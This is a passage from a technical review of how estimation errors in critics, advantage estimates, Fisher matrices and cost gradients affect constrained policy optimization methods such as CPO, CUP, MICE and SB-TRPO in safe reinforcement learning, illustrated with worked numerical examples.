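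Achiam and colleagues describe the three-value comparison only in words, so the size of the difference is unknown. Their result shows that a setting can leave b̂ unbiased and still be the worst choice for safety. Later experiments have not always followed their advice to tune λ separately for costs. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) lists a single λ of 0.95, the default in the software library used, for CPO and every other baseline.

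### Evidence that cost critics predict too little

Lowering λ makes the estimate depend more on the critic, so it helps only if the critic is reasonably accurate. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested the critic's accuracy in CPO and in PID Lagrangian, a primal-dual method that sets its multiplier from the size, running total and rate of change of the constraint violation. At points during training, it compared the critic's predictions for various states with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes run with the current policy. The predictions were consistently and significantly too low, in both algorithms and across several environments.

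An algorithm that always uses the lowest of several noisy cost predictions tends to underestimate cost, even if each prediction is right on average. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 5, and the critic's prediction for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two predictions is 4 three times out of four and 6 otherwise, so it averages 4.5. Q-learning for costs trains its predictions on targets that contain the minimum over the next actions, so the underestimate passes from each state to the states before it.

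CPO's critic predicts the cost from a state, averaged over the actions of the current policy, and its training never takes a minimum over actions. Gao and colleagues extend the argument to methods with a separate policy by citing a result from TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies. TD3 updates the policy by following the gradient of the critic's prediction for the chosen action, which steers the policy toward actions whose costs the critic underestimates. CPO's policy is stochastic, and its advantages combine the critic's predictions with observed costs. CPO still favors actions whose costs are underestimated, so a weaker version of the effect is plausible. But the next batch comes from the new policy, and training the critic on it should correct the error rather than compound it.

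Other causes could also make the predictions too low. A critic trained on earlier policies lags when costs rise, as they may early in training while the agent learns to earn reward. A new network whose predictions start near zero will underestimate positive costs until it has learned their scale. Both effects should fade once costs settle, and lag should produce overestimates while costs fall. Lag alone does not easily explain the persistent shortfall that Gao and colleagues describe. They also normalize costs in their implementation for stability, but don't specify whether the 1,000-episode averages are on the same scale. If they are not, some of the measured gap comes from the change of scale.

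An identity in CPO's appendix offers another way to check a critic. For any critic, however inaccurate, Achiam and colleagues showed that

    J_C(π) − E[ V̂(s₀) ] = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ e_t ]

where s₀ is the starting state and the average on the right gives later steps the usual discounted weights. A positive average one-step error therefore means that the critic underestimates cost at the start of trajectories. The signal is small: at γ = 0.995, a critic that is too low by 2 has an average one-step error of only 0.01. The check also reveals nothing about which states the critic gets wrong.

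A uniform underestimate by the critic would not bias CPO's updates, because it cancels out of the cost gradient and the cost gap c does not involve the critic. The critic can cause violations through the gradient only if it underestimates cost more after dangerous actions than after safe ones. Gao and colleagues argue that underestimates in high-cost regions are the harmful ones. This is plausible, since a critic that predicted 80 percent of the true cost everywhere would have its largest errors in the most dangerous states. But they measured the average gap between predicted and true cost, not how the gap varies between the actions available in a state.

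### Adding an intrinsic cost

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an artificial cost near states that have already proved dangerous. The algorithm keeps a memory of states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It compresses each state with a random projection, finds the 10 stored states nearest to the agent's current one, and computes the intrinsic cost

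    c_I = √( K₁ + K₂ + … + K₁₀ ),   K = 0.001 / (squared distance + 0.001)

K is 1 when the current state matches a stored one and falls quickly with distance, reaching 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. MICE normalizes the result, multiplies it by a factor, and adds it to the real cost, both when it trains the critic and when it computes cost advantages. The factor rises when the critic underestimates the observed discounted costs and drops when it overestimates them.

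Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a simulated robot must run below a speed limit. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with a cost limit of 25 and six random seeds per method. MICE had fewer violations than the baselines while earning similar or higher reward, and in the running tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training. The gap between predicted and true costs approached zero. Gao and colleagues also trained two critics and used the higher prediction, which reduced the underestimate but did not remove it. This doesn't show that minimization caused the underestimate, because taking the higher of two predictions raises the result regardless of why the predictions were low.

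Besides changing the critic's accuracy, MICE tightens the constraint, because the intrinsic cost counts toward the limit and leaves less room for real cost. Its bound on the next policy's cost return contains d − I in place of the limit d, where I is the expected discounted sum of the weighted intrinsic costs. MICE would therefore reduce violations even if the original critic had been perfect.

To test whether MICE is simply more conservative, Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Reward fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. The result supports the idea that it matters where the extra cost applies, but a constant is a weak alternative because it is the same for every action, so it drops out of the cost gradient and gives the policy no information about which actions to avoid. A comparison with CPO at a limit lowered by I would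 better separate the benefit of a more accurate critic from that of a stricter constraint.

The predictions also provably converge to the correct values if the number of states is finite and each state has a stored value, instead of a neural network predicting the values. The proof relies on the intrinsic cost shrinking to zero over time. The formula for the factor includes γⁿ after n updates, which drives the factor toward zero even if the critic is still underestimating costs.

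### Training without a critic

Dropping the critic removes its bias, and cost advantages are then estimated from observed costs alone. Wagner and colleagues compared this option with GAE in SB-TRPO, an algorithm for tasks where the cost limit is zero. Each SB-TRPO update finds the largest cost reduction that the linear model predicts within the trust region, requires a fixed fraction of it, called the safety bias, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. A higher safety bias puts more of each step into reducing cost.

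The version without a critic uses Monte Carlo estimates, which are the observed returns from each step onward. This is GAE at λ = 1 with no prediction subtracted. The other version uses GAE with λ = 0.95. Both trained for 20 million steps with five random seeds. Safe probability is the fraction of episodes with no cost, and safe reward is the average reward over all episodes, counting those with any cost as zero.

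| Task | Monte Carlo, safety bias 0.75 | GAE, safety bias 0.75 | GAE, safety bias 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal: safe probability | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Car Goal: safe reward | 1.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Point Goal: safe probability | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Point Goal: safe reward | 1.6 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Car Circle: safe probability | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Car Circle: safe reward | 7.5 | 10.2 | 8 |
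| Swimmer Velocity: safe probability | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Swimmer Velocity: safe reward | 48 | 0.67 | 18 |

At a safety bias of 0.75, the GAE version was less safe on Car Goal but earned about four times as much safe reward. An underestimating cost critic could explain this, but so could a better reward gradient, which would let the algorithm gain more from the freedom the safety bias leaves it. Raising the safety bias to 0.8 nearly closed the safety gap on Car Goal and closed it on Point Goal. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the two versions offer similar trade-offs between safety and reward once the safety bias is adjusted. On Swimmer Velocity at 0.75, the GAE version was slightly safer but earned almost nothing, although results there varied widely between runs.

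The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the cost critic. The code contains one variant with a critic for reward only and another with critics for both reward and cost, and the results do not show which one produced the GAE rows. The cost estimates would involve no critic in the first variant and would change together with the reward estimates in the second.

It also does not contradict CPO's trouble at λ = 1. SB-TRPO requires a fraction of the predicted cost reduction, not a fixed amount, so doubling the length of the cost gradient would leave its step unchanged. This makes it less vulnerable to the overestimated gradients that Achiam and colleagues blamed for unsafe steps, although noise still affects the gradient's direction. Neither version came close to perfect safety on the Goal tasks. Wagner and colleagues suggest that sparse costs and noise in the estimated gradients limit all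 the methods they tested.

The clearest difference was in computation time. On Point Goal, updates without critics took about one-thirtieth as long as updates with GAE, so the main results came from the Monte Carlo version.

### What bounds written for GAE cover

CPO's guarantee uses exact cost advantages, but the algorithm estimates them with GAE. In *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) aimed to close this gap for their algorithm, CUP, which first improves reward and then projects the policy back toward the cost limit. Like CPO's, their bound on the change in cost return combines a prediction from the old policy's data with a penalty for the distance between the policies, but their prediction uses GAE. At λ = 0, the bound matches CPO's.

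The general theorem behind CUP's cost bound holds for any critic, but the bound itself sets the critic equal to the old policy's exact expected cost. The guarantee for CUP's updates relies on that bound and on exact averages. Under these assumptions there is no statistical reason to prefer one λ over another, because GAE with an exact critic gives the correct advantage on average at every λ, and its variance has no effect when averages are exact. The bound therefore omits both the bias that makes a low λ risky and the noise that made λ = 1 unsafe in CPO's experiments.

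Achiam and colleagues also proved a version of CPO's bound for an arbitrary critic, which gives an idea of the effect of critic error. The penalty in this bound is proportional to the distance between the two policies multiplied by the largest average one-step error in any state under the new policy. Both factors shrink as the policies get closer if the critic is exact, but if it is inaccurate, the largest average error stays above zero even when the policies are identical. Halving the policy change then halves the penalty rather than cutting it to about a quarter, so a shorter step no longer makes the penalty small relative to the predicted change in cost.

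The way CUP's penalty depends on λ is also doubtful. As printed, the penalty is zero at λ = 1, which would make the forecast a strict upper limit on the change in cost. A two-step task shows that this cannot be right in general. Suppose that under the old policy a robot goes to a doorway with probability 0.1 and, once there, stops in someone's way with probability 0.1, at a cost of 1. The cost return is then 0.01. A new policy raises both probabilities to 0.5, which raises the cost return by 0.24, to 0.25. A forecast from the old policy's data adds 0.4 × 0.1 for the first change and 0.1 × 0.4 for the second, for a total of 0.08. The forecast omits the additional 0.16 from making both changes at once, and a zero penalty does not account for it.

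For λ between 0 and 1, the printed penalty grows with the number of states. At γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.95, a task with 1,000 states would have a penalty about 47 times CPO's, apart from a factor for the size of the one-step errors. The robot tasks in the experiments have continuous states, so the formula gives no finite bound for them. An earlier version of the work, *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), has the number of states in the denominator instead, so the penalty would shrink as the number of states grows.

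In experiments, CUP's average cost at the end of training was below the limit in all five main robot tasks, while CPO exceeded the limit in three. But CUP also replaces CPO's linear and quadratic approximations with direct optimization, and it carries its cost multiplier over from one update to the next, as primal-dual methods do. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from using GAE in the bound.

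## Error in the Fisher matrix and in the predicted effect of a step

CPO always multiplies the cost gradient b by the inverse of the Fisher matrix H, both in the direction of a recovery step, H⁻¹b, and in s = bᵀH⁻¹b, which determines the largest predicted cost change, √(2δs). H⁻¹ therefore multiplies any noise in b before it affects the update, and H is also only an estimate from the batch.

### What H measures

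H converts a change in parameters into a change in behavior. Suppose one parameter of the delivery robot's policy controls its speed everywhere, and another controls its speed only at railroad crossings, which are one in 1,000 of the states it visits. The trust region limits the KL divergence averaged over states, so a change to the crossing parameter uses about a thousandth as much of the radius as the same change to the general one. Multiplying b by H⁻¹ accounts for this, so the step moves furthest in parameters that appear to have little effect on average behavior.

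The estimated effect of the crossing parameter on the KL divergence depends on how many crossings the batch includes. If 5,000 sampled states include two crossings instead of the expected five, the estimate of the Fisher matrix H for that parameter is 40 percent of the true value. A change to the parameter with an estimated KL divergence of 0.01 then has a true KL divergence of 0.025. If the batch includes no crossings, the estimated KL divergence of the change is zero.

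### Two ways to estimate H

The score z = ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the recorded action more likely. With N now counting time steps, the two common estimates of H are

    Hessian of KL:     (1/N) × sum over states of ∇²KL(current policy, new policy)
    score products:    (1/N) × [ z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + z_N z_Nᵀ ]

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, taken here at the current policy. Both estimates equal H on average, and *Understanding the Effects of Second-Order Approximations in Natural Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines H as the expected score product. CPO and the algorithm it builds on, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which has no cost limits, both use the Hessian. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) explains that the Hessian averages over all the actions the policy could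 take in a state, so it does not depend on which action the policy chose.

Estimating the Fisher matrix from the Hessian of the KL divergence is usually less noisy than estimating it from products of scores. Suppose a policy draws a steering angle from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and one parameter shifts the mean. The Hessian is exactly 1 in every state. The score is the recorded angle minus the mean, and its square averages 1 with a standard deviation of √2, so an estimate from 100 actions has a standard error of 14 percent. In general, the Hessian in a state is the average of the score products over the policy's actions in that state. With independent samples, it therefore removes the variance from the actions and leaves only the variance from the states. Within a trajectory, actions also influence later states, so the two sources of error could in principle offset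 each other.

Schulman and colleagues compared the two estimates on simulated robots that learned to swim, hop and walk, and found similar rates of improvement. But their batches contained more than 120 time steps per policy parameter. CPO's simulated humanoid has a policy network with 102 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and 10 outputs, for a total of 9,012 parameters, including the 10 that set the action variances. Its batch of 50,000 steps provides only 5.5 steps per parameter, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two estimates would perform there.

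### Conjugate gradient, damping and subsampling

For 9,012 parameters, H has 81 million entries, so CPO solves Hv = b by conjugate gradient instead of inverting H. The method starts from v = 0, and each iteration uses one product of H with a vector to improve v along a new direction. An exact solution could take as many iterations as there are parameters, but Schulman and colleagues found that 10 worked well and that more did not speed up learning.

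Stopping early makes bᵀv, the estimate of s, too low, because it rises toward s with each iteration. If 10 iterations recover 81 percent of s, a step along v achieves 90 percent of the largest predicted cost change, because the change is proportional to the square root of bᵀv. Much of the shortfall can come from directions of low curvature, where H is small. For example, if H is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and b = (1, 1), then s is 1.01, of which the second direction contributes 1. One iteration gives about 0.04, and two give the full amount.

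Damping replaces H with H + βI, where I is the identity matrix and β is a small constant. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) notes that damping may be important when a policy has many more parameters than the batch has samples, and that the best β may depend on the sample size. Damping has little effect where curvature is far above β and a strong effect where it is far below. With β = 0.1, damping lowers s in the example from 1.01 to 0.92. If the second curvature were 0.01 instead of 1, it would lower s from 100 to 9. This helps if the low curvature is due to sampling noise, but if the curvature really is that low, the algorithm loses most of the available cost reduction.

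Subsampling saves computation because each product with H takes about as long as computing the gradient. On the full batch, 10 conjugate gradient iterations would take more than 90 percent of the time needed to compute the step direction. Schulman and colleagues recommend computing H from a tenth of the data, which they say does not severely degrade the step. If the samples are independent, this makes the random errors in H about three times as large. For the humanoid, a tenth of the batch is 5,000 steps, and a 9,012 by 9,012 matrix formed by summing 5,000 outer products of score vectors can't be inverted. The Hessian is less vulnerable to this problem because each state contributes information about 10 action means instead of one recorded action.

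Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization*, analyze the case where the sampled Fisher matrix H has no inverse. The equation Hv = b then usually has no exact solution, and the best approximate solution isn't unique, because the data contain no information about KL divergence in some directions. They argue that standard TRPO does not restrict its steps to the directions the data cover, which makes its updates unstable and inefficient when samples are few. CPO's derivation assumes that H is invertible, so it does not cover this case.

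Conjugate gradient also uses the same sample to choose its directions and to decide how far to move along each. *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024) tests this on a trained convolutional network against a version that uses a separate batch for each purpose. Ordinary conjugate gradient diverged after about 10 iterations even when it used the entire training set, so more iterations do not guarantee a better step.

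### Noise in b inflates s

Suppose H is exact and the estimated cost gradient is b̂ = b + e, where the error e averages zero. Then

    b̂ᵀH⁻¹b̂ = s + 2bᵀH⁻¹e + eᵀH⁻¹e

The middle term averages zero. The last term is never negative, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If b̂ is an average of N independent samples and Σ is the covariance matrix of one sample, e has covariance Σ/N, and

    average estimate of s = s + tr(H⁻¹Σ)/N

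where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries.

A rough calculation shows how large this can be. Each time step contributes its estimated cost advantage times its score, divided by 1 − γ. Let a be the typical (root-mean-square) size of the estimated advantages. If this size is unrelated to the score and the true gradient is small next to a single sample's noise, Σ is approximately a²H/(1 − γ)². For n parameters, the inflation of s is then

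    (n/N) × a²/(1 − γ)²

Substituting this for s in √(2δs) gives the cost change that the algorithm would predict from noise alone. With the humanoid's settings, this change is about 12a. If a is one-third, the algorithm would typically predict that it could change the cost return by 4, even if the true gradient were zero.

The squares of the true and spurious parts add. If the true largest cost change is 3 and noise alone would produce 4, the estimate is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A batch four times as large would halve the noise part and reduce the estimate to 3.6. A smaller δ would not reduce the relative error, because it shrinks both parts in the same proportion. Raising the GAE parameter λ for costs increases a, which fits Achiam and colleagues' observation that λ = 1 exaggerated the cost gradient. Dependence between time steps can increase the inflation further.

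The error bound that Queeney and colleagues derive for the policy gradient also depends on n/N. They measure the squared error relative to the noise in one sample, and when n is large, their bound is close to n/N, up to a constant. At 95 percent confidence, the humanoid's numbers give 0.187, compared with 0.180 for n/N. This bound also assumes independent samples.

Noise in the reward gradient g inflates gᵀH⁻¹g in the same way. The remaining quantity in CPO's formula, gᵀH⁻¹b, can be too high or too low, because g and b are estimated from the same batch and their errors may be correlated. If the robot's fastest trips in that batch happened to be its most crowded, the estimate would exaggerate the conflict between speed and safety.

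### Inverting a sampled matrix inflates it

Errors in H introduce a second bias, even if b is exact. If a curvature of 1 is estimated as 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the estimate is correct on average, but its inverse averages 1.33 rather than 1, because underestimates change the inverse more than overestimates do. With many parameters, the sampled matrix has some directions in which curvature is much too low, and these dominate its inverse.

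For N independent Gaussian score vectors in n dimensions, a standard result about the inverse Wishart distribution gives the exact bias:

    average of Ĥ⁻¹ = N/(N − n − 1) × H⁻¹

The table applies this to the humanoid's 9,012 parameters. The third column is approximately the square root of the second. The last column, derived from the same distribution, is the true KL divergence of a recovery step whose KL divergence the algorithm estimates to be exactly δ.

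| Time steps N | Inflation of H⁻¹ and s | Inflation of the largest predicted cost change | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.04δ |
| 100,000 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.21δ |
| 50,000 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.49δ |
| 20,000 | 1.82 | 1.35 | 3.3δ |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | about 100δ |

At CPO's batch size of 50,000, the largest predicted cost change is 10 percent larger than a step inside the true trust region can produce. If b is exact, the linear model predicts the effect of the actual step correctly, but the step gets the extra 10 percent by leaving the trust region, with a KL divergence of 0.0149 instead of 0.01. By contrast, any cost reduction that noise in b adds to the prediction does not occur at all.

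Backtracking can't reliably catch the excess KL divergence because it measures the divergence on the data already collected, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes for TRPO. A step that changes behavior mainly in states missing from the batch still passes the check.

The factor of 1.22 is only illustrative. CPO estimates H with the less noisy Hessian, and damping and early stopping limit the influence of directions with very low curvature, so the real inflation may be smaller. Dependence between consecutive states increases the inflation. Real score vectors also aren't Gaussian, since their size depends on the state.

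The formula also assumes that b does not depend on the sampled matrix, but CPO estimates both from the same batch. When H is estimated from score products, the errors in b and H can cancel. If the scores in one direction are unusually large, both b and H come out larger, and dividing one by the other removes much of the error. If the advantages are an exact linear function of the scores, the errors cancel completely and s has no bias.

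### How a noisy direction weakens a recovery step

A recovery step always extends to the estimated edge of the trust region. Its formula divides by √(b̂ᵀH⁻¹b̂), so the step depends on the direction of b̂ but not on its length. The step is therefore equally long whether b̂ is accurate or almost entirely noise.

Multiplying the step by the true gradient b gives its real effect according to the linear model, taking H as exact:

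    true change in cost = −√(2δs) × cos φ

    cos φ = bᵀH⁻¹b̂ / √( bᵀH⁻¹b × b̂ᵀH⁻¹b̂ )

This is the cosine of the angle φ between the true and estimated gradients, measured with H⁻¹. It is 1 for a perfect estimate, 0 for a useless one and negative for a step that raises cost. When the random error is spread over many directions, its average is approximately

    1/√(1 + tr(H⁻¹Σ)/(Ns))

In the example where noise raised the largest predicted cost change from 3 to 5, the cosine is 3/5. The algorithm predicts that the step will reduce the cost by 5, but the actual reduction is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the policy were 9 over the limit and these numbers stayed the same, the algorithm would predict that two steps were enough but would need five. With perfect estimates, it would need three.

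KL divergence is quadratic in the step, so the part of the step that lowers cost accounts for cos²φ of the divergence, or 36 percent here. The other 64 percent comes from changes to the policy that do not lower cost in the linear model. These changes can reduce reward, and they can raise cost through effects that the linear model omits. The line search provides little protection because it reuses the same noisy advantages.

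### Measured gradient quality

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured how closely batch gradients of reward point along the true gradient. They froze policies at various stages of training and computed a reference gradient from about two million trajectories for each. The average cosine between a batch gradient and the reference closely followed

    c / √(1 + ν/B)

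where B is the number of trajectories in the batch. The noise scale ν is the variance of a single-trajectory estimate divided by the squared length of its average. The constant c is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach, and it is below 1 if a biased critic turns the gradient away from the true direction. The median error of the formula was 0.003 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 0.015 on a pendulum task. The same derivation shows that noise multiplies the average squared length of the gradient by 1 + ν/B, which is the inflation of s in the special case where H is the identity matrix.

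On HalfCheetah, the noise scale of a method without a critic rose from 144 trajectories for 5-step episodes to 4,032 for 200-step episodes. The method compares each trajectory's reward with the average of a group from the same starting state, so its c is 1. Applying the formula to the numbers of trajectories in CPO's batches gives these average cosines:

| Trajectories in batch | 5-step episodes | 25-step episodes | 200-step episodes |
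|---|---|---|---|
| 50, as in Humanoid-Circle | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 200, as in Ant-Circle | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 3,333, as in Point-Gather | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

A cosine of 0.11 would leave a recovery step with about a ninth of its possible effect. CPO's cost gradient may be more accurate than this, because the agent in these experiments received a single reward at the end of each episode, while CPO observes costs at every step and uses a critic. Estimates that used a critic had lower noise scales in 66 of 90 comparisons on HalfCheetah, although their c was always lower too. Other differences could make CPO's gradient less accurate. Its humanoid has episodes five times as long as those Wei and colleagues used and a larger network than their 5,772-parameter policy, and rare costs add further noise.

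The noise scale also rose sharply on the pendulum once performance leveled off, because the true gradient shrank. The noise in a recovery step would likewise be large relative to the true cost gradient where cost barely responds to small changes in the policy, and the step would still use the full radius.

These are ordinary cosines, and the cosine measured with H⁻¹ can be very different. Take the earlier H, with 100 and 1 on its diagonal. If b = (1, 0) and b̂ = (1, 1), the ordinary cosine is 0.71, but the H⁻¹ cosine is only 0.10, because the error lies in the direction of low curvature. If b = (0, 1) instead, the ordinary cosine is still 0.71, but the H⁻¹ cosine is 0.995. A lemma in *Prism-GRPO* (2026) relates the two kinds of cosine through the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest curvature to its smallest. The closer this ratio is to 1, the less the two cosines can differ.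 Wei and colleagues caution against using their cosines to rank methods that multiply the gradient by a matrix, as CPO does.

Low cosines also occur outside robotics. *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024) compares REINFORCE with a gradient estimate that differentiates through the simulator, across 10,080 parameter settings. REINFORCE weights scores by observed returns, much as CPO weights them by advantages. With a single trajectory, the simulator-based estimate had a much higher average cosine with the true gradient than REINFORCE had with 1,000. This suggests that the score-based estimate is the main source of the noise, but the alternative requires a differentiable simulator.

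Measuring a cosine during training is difficult. *GradAlign* (2026) selects training problems for language models by comparing policy gradients. Its two independent sets of cosine estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with 32 samples per problem, 0.49 with 128, and 0.79 with 512.

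## How estimation error changes the choice between a feasible step and a recovery step

Before CPO computes an update, it checks whether any step inside the trust region can bring the predicted cost down to the limit. The check uses estimates of c, b and H, so errors in all three affect the result. A wrong result can make CPO accept lower reward to fix a violation that does not exist, or keep optimizing reward while the policy is well over the limit.

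### Deriving the test

In the linear model, a step x changes the cost gap from c to c + bᵀx. The largest reduction comes from minimizing bᵀx subject to ½xᵀHx ≤ δ, which Agnihotri and colleagues solve with a Lagrange multiplier λ. At the minimum, b + λHx = 0, so x = −(1/λ)H⁻¹b. Substituting this into ½xᵀHx = δ gives λ = √(s/2δ), where s = bᵀH⁻¹b, and therefore

    x = −√(2δ/s) × H⁻¹b
    bᵀx = −√(2δs)

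The first line is the recovery step, and the second is its effect on the predicted cost. The size of that effect, m = √(2δs), is the largest predicted cost change. The opposite step raises the predicted cost by m, so the trust region contains steps for every predicted gap from c − m to c + m. This gives three cases:

| Estimated gap | Predicted cost inside the trust region | Update |
|---|---|---|
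| ĉ > m | Above the limit for every step | Recovery step |
| −m ≤ ĉ ≤ m | Above the limit for some steps, below it for others | Reward step with the cost constraint |
| ĉ < −m | Below the limit for every step | Reward step without the cost constraint |

OmniSafe's code makes the same comparison using the sign of 2δ − ĉ²/s, which is positive when ĉ lies between −m and m. It logs which case applies at every update, so a user can count how often each one occurs.

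The theorem in the appendix of Achiam and colleagues writes the trust region as xᵀHx ≤ δ, without the factor ½, so it compares c²/s with δ. The update in the main text requires a comparison with 2δ, and the recovery formula there uses 2δ. If a programmer copied the theorem's test and the recovery formula as printed, then for δ = 0.01 and s = 100 the program would switch to recovery when the gap exceeds 1, although a recovery step lowers the predicted cost by 1.41. At a gap of 1.2, it would take a recovery step even though a feasible step exists. OmniSafe's code avoids this by using 2δ throughout.

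### How the step changes as the gap grows

When the cost constraint determines the step, the solution has two parts:

    x = −(c/s) × H⁻¹b + y

The first part lowers the predicted cost by exactly c, or raises it if c is negative. The second part, y, raises reward without changing the predicted cost. The first part uses a fraction (c/m)² of the allowed KL divergence and leaves the rest for y. When m is 1.41, the first part uses 12.5 percent if c is 0.5, half if c is 1, and all of it if c is 1.41.

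At c = m, the feasible step must use the whole trust region to reduce cost, so it is identical to the recovery step. Achiam and colleagues justify their recovery direction by this limit. Because the steps on either side of the threshold are similar, misjudging a gap close to it does little harm. The harm is larger when ĉ falls well on the wrong side of m.

### How often the test gives the wrong answer

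If ĉ is approximately normal with standard error SE, and m is exact, then

    chance of a recovery step = Φ((c − m) / SE)
    chance of dropping the constraint = Φ(−(c + m) / SE)

For δ = 0.01, s = 100 and an SE of 1, m is 1.41. A policy with a true gap of 0.5 is over the limit, but a feasible step can correct it. The algorithm takes an unnecessary recovery step in 18 percent of batches and drops the constraint in 3 percent. If the true gap is 2, the policy needs a recovery step, but the algorithm does not take one in 28 percent of batches.

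These chances change with s, which depends on how strongly small policy changes affect cost:

| s | m | Recovery step when c = 0.5 | Constraint dropped when c = 0.5 | Recovery step when c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.28 | 59% (needed) | 22% | 96% (needed) |
| 25 | 0.71 | 42% (needless) | 11% | 90% (needed) |
| 100 | 1.41 | 18% (needless) | 3% | 72% (needed) |
| 400 | 2.83 | 1% (needless) | 0.04% | 20% (needless) |

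When m is small compared with the SE, the middle case becomes rare. At s = 4 and a gap of 0.5, the algorithm ignores either reward or cost entirely in four out of five batches. Shrinking the trust region also makes the middle case rarer, because cutting δ to a quarter halves m but leaves the SE unchanged. Shorter steps therefore make this kind of mistake more frequent, though each one is smaller.

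OmniSafe's code makes m much smaller relative to ĉ because it measures c as a total per episode but averages b over time steps without the factor 1/(1 − γ) (see the section on the cost return). At γ = 0.995, a value of 1.41 for m becomes 0.007. With an SE of 1, fewer than 1 percent of batches would then fall in the middle case, so the sign of ĉ alone would almost always decide the update. Rescaling the costs used for b, such as through cost normalization, could change the ratio of m to ĉ.

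OmniSafe's policy gradient code also averages logged episode costs over a window of 50 episodes. With batches of 20 episodes, 30 of those 50 come from earlier policies. Suppose the limit is 10 and an update lowers the cost return from 12 to 8. The average after the next batch is (30 × 12 + 20 × 8)/50 = 10.4, so the policy still appears to violate the constraint. If m is below 0.4, the algorithm takes another, unnecessary recovery step.

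Rare, high-cost events can eliminate the middle case. The delivery robot that occasionally gets stuck in a crowd has a true cost return of 15 against a limit of 10. In the 47 percent of 50-trip batches in which it never gets stuck, ĉ is −10. If the critic also predicts no cost, b and m are zero, so the algorithm drops the constraint even though the policy is 5 over the limit. If the robot gets stuck once, ĉ jumps to 10, and the algorithm takes a recovery step unless m is at least 10.

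### What a wrong choice costs

The harm depends on how much reward and cost conflict. In the following example, b, H and the reward gradient are exact, and m is 1.41. The best step for reward alone raises cost by 0.71, half of m.

At a true gap of 0.5, the correct feasible step brings cost to the limit and gains 63 percent as much reward as an unconstrained reward step. A needless recovery step instead loses 50 percent as much reward as the unconstrained step would gain, and takes the policy 0.91 below the limit. If reward and cost did not conflict, the recovery step would not reduce reward, but it would still waste the update.

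When the true gap c is 2, a recovery step would leave the policy 0.59 over the limit. If the algorithm takes a feasible step instead, it lowers the predicted cost by the estimated gap ĉ, so the new gap is c − ĉ. Over the batches where this happens, the new gap averages about 1.2, twice as large as after a recovery step. In about 2 percent of all batches, ĉ is negative and the step can raise the cost further. For example, if ĉ is −0.5, the new gap is 2.5.

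CPO's threshold for switching to a recovery step depends only on which steps the linear model allows, so it is the same whether the cost represents minor wear on a motor or injury to a pedestrian. A user who considers a missed recovery much worse than a needless one would want the algorithm to switch at a smaller ĉ.

### How an inflated threshold delays recovery

The analysis so far treats m as exact, but random error in b tends to inflate s, which raises the threshold m. If s is 100 but is estimated as 400, the estimated m is 2.83 instead of 1.41. At a true gap of 2, this lowers the chance of a recovery step from 72 to 20 percent. The same error also makes the algorithm less likely to drop the constraint, so it enlarges the middle case.

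A more accurate ĉ does not fix this. If ĉ is exactly 2, the algorithm takes a feasible step that is predicted to lower cost by 2. The part of the step meant to lower cost lowers it by only 0.5, a quarter of the prediction, if the error in b is unrelated to the true cost and reward gradients. The other part, y, is meant to leave cost unchanged, but the algorithm computes it from the noisy gradient, which removes too little of the true cost gradient from the reward direction. With the same conflict between reward and cost as before, y raises true cost by 0.39. Overall, the step lowers true cost by about 0.11, while a recovery step computed from the same noisy gradient would have lowered it by 0.71.

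Errors in c and s can also be correlated. A batch with unusually few costly events tends to have a low ĉ and small cost advantages, which reduce the estimated m. Both errors make the algorithm more likely to drop the constraint. A batch with many costly events raises both ĉ and the estimated m, and the higher m prevents some needless recovery steps.

### What the line search can detect

CPO's backtracking line search shortens a feasible or recovery step until the recomputed forecasts pass its checks. OmniSafe's code tries up to 20 lengths, each 80 percent of the previous one, so the shortest is about 1.4 percent of the original. It accepts the first length that meets these conditions:

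- The KL divergence, averaged over the states in the batch, is at most δ. The version in OmniSafe's documentation allows 1.5δ.
- The forecast cost rises by no more than −ĉ if ĉ is negative, and does not rise at all otherwise.
- The forecast reward does not fall. This condition applies only when ĉ is negative.

If no step length passes, the policy does not change until the next batch. *ACPO*'s line search follows the same rule, according to *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025).

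The search works well for some errors in the linear model. Suppose ĉ is −1 and the linear model predicts that the full step raises cost by 1, but a quadratic term of 0.3 brings the recomputed forecast to 1.3. At 80 percent of the length, the linear part is 0.8 and the quadratic part is 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.19, for a total of 0.99, so the shorter step passes.

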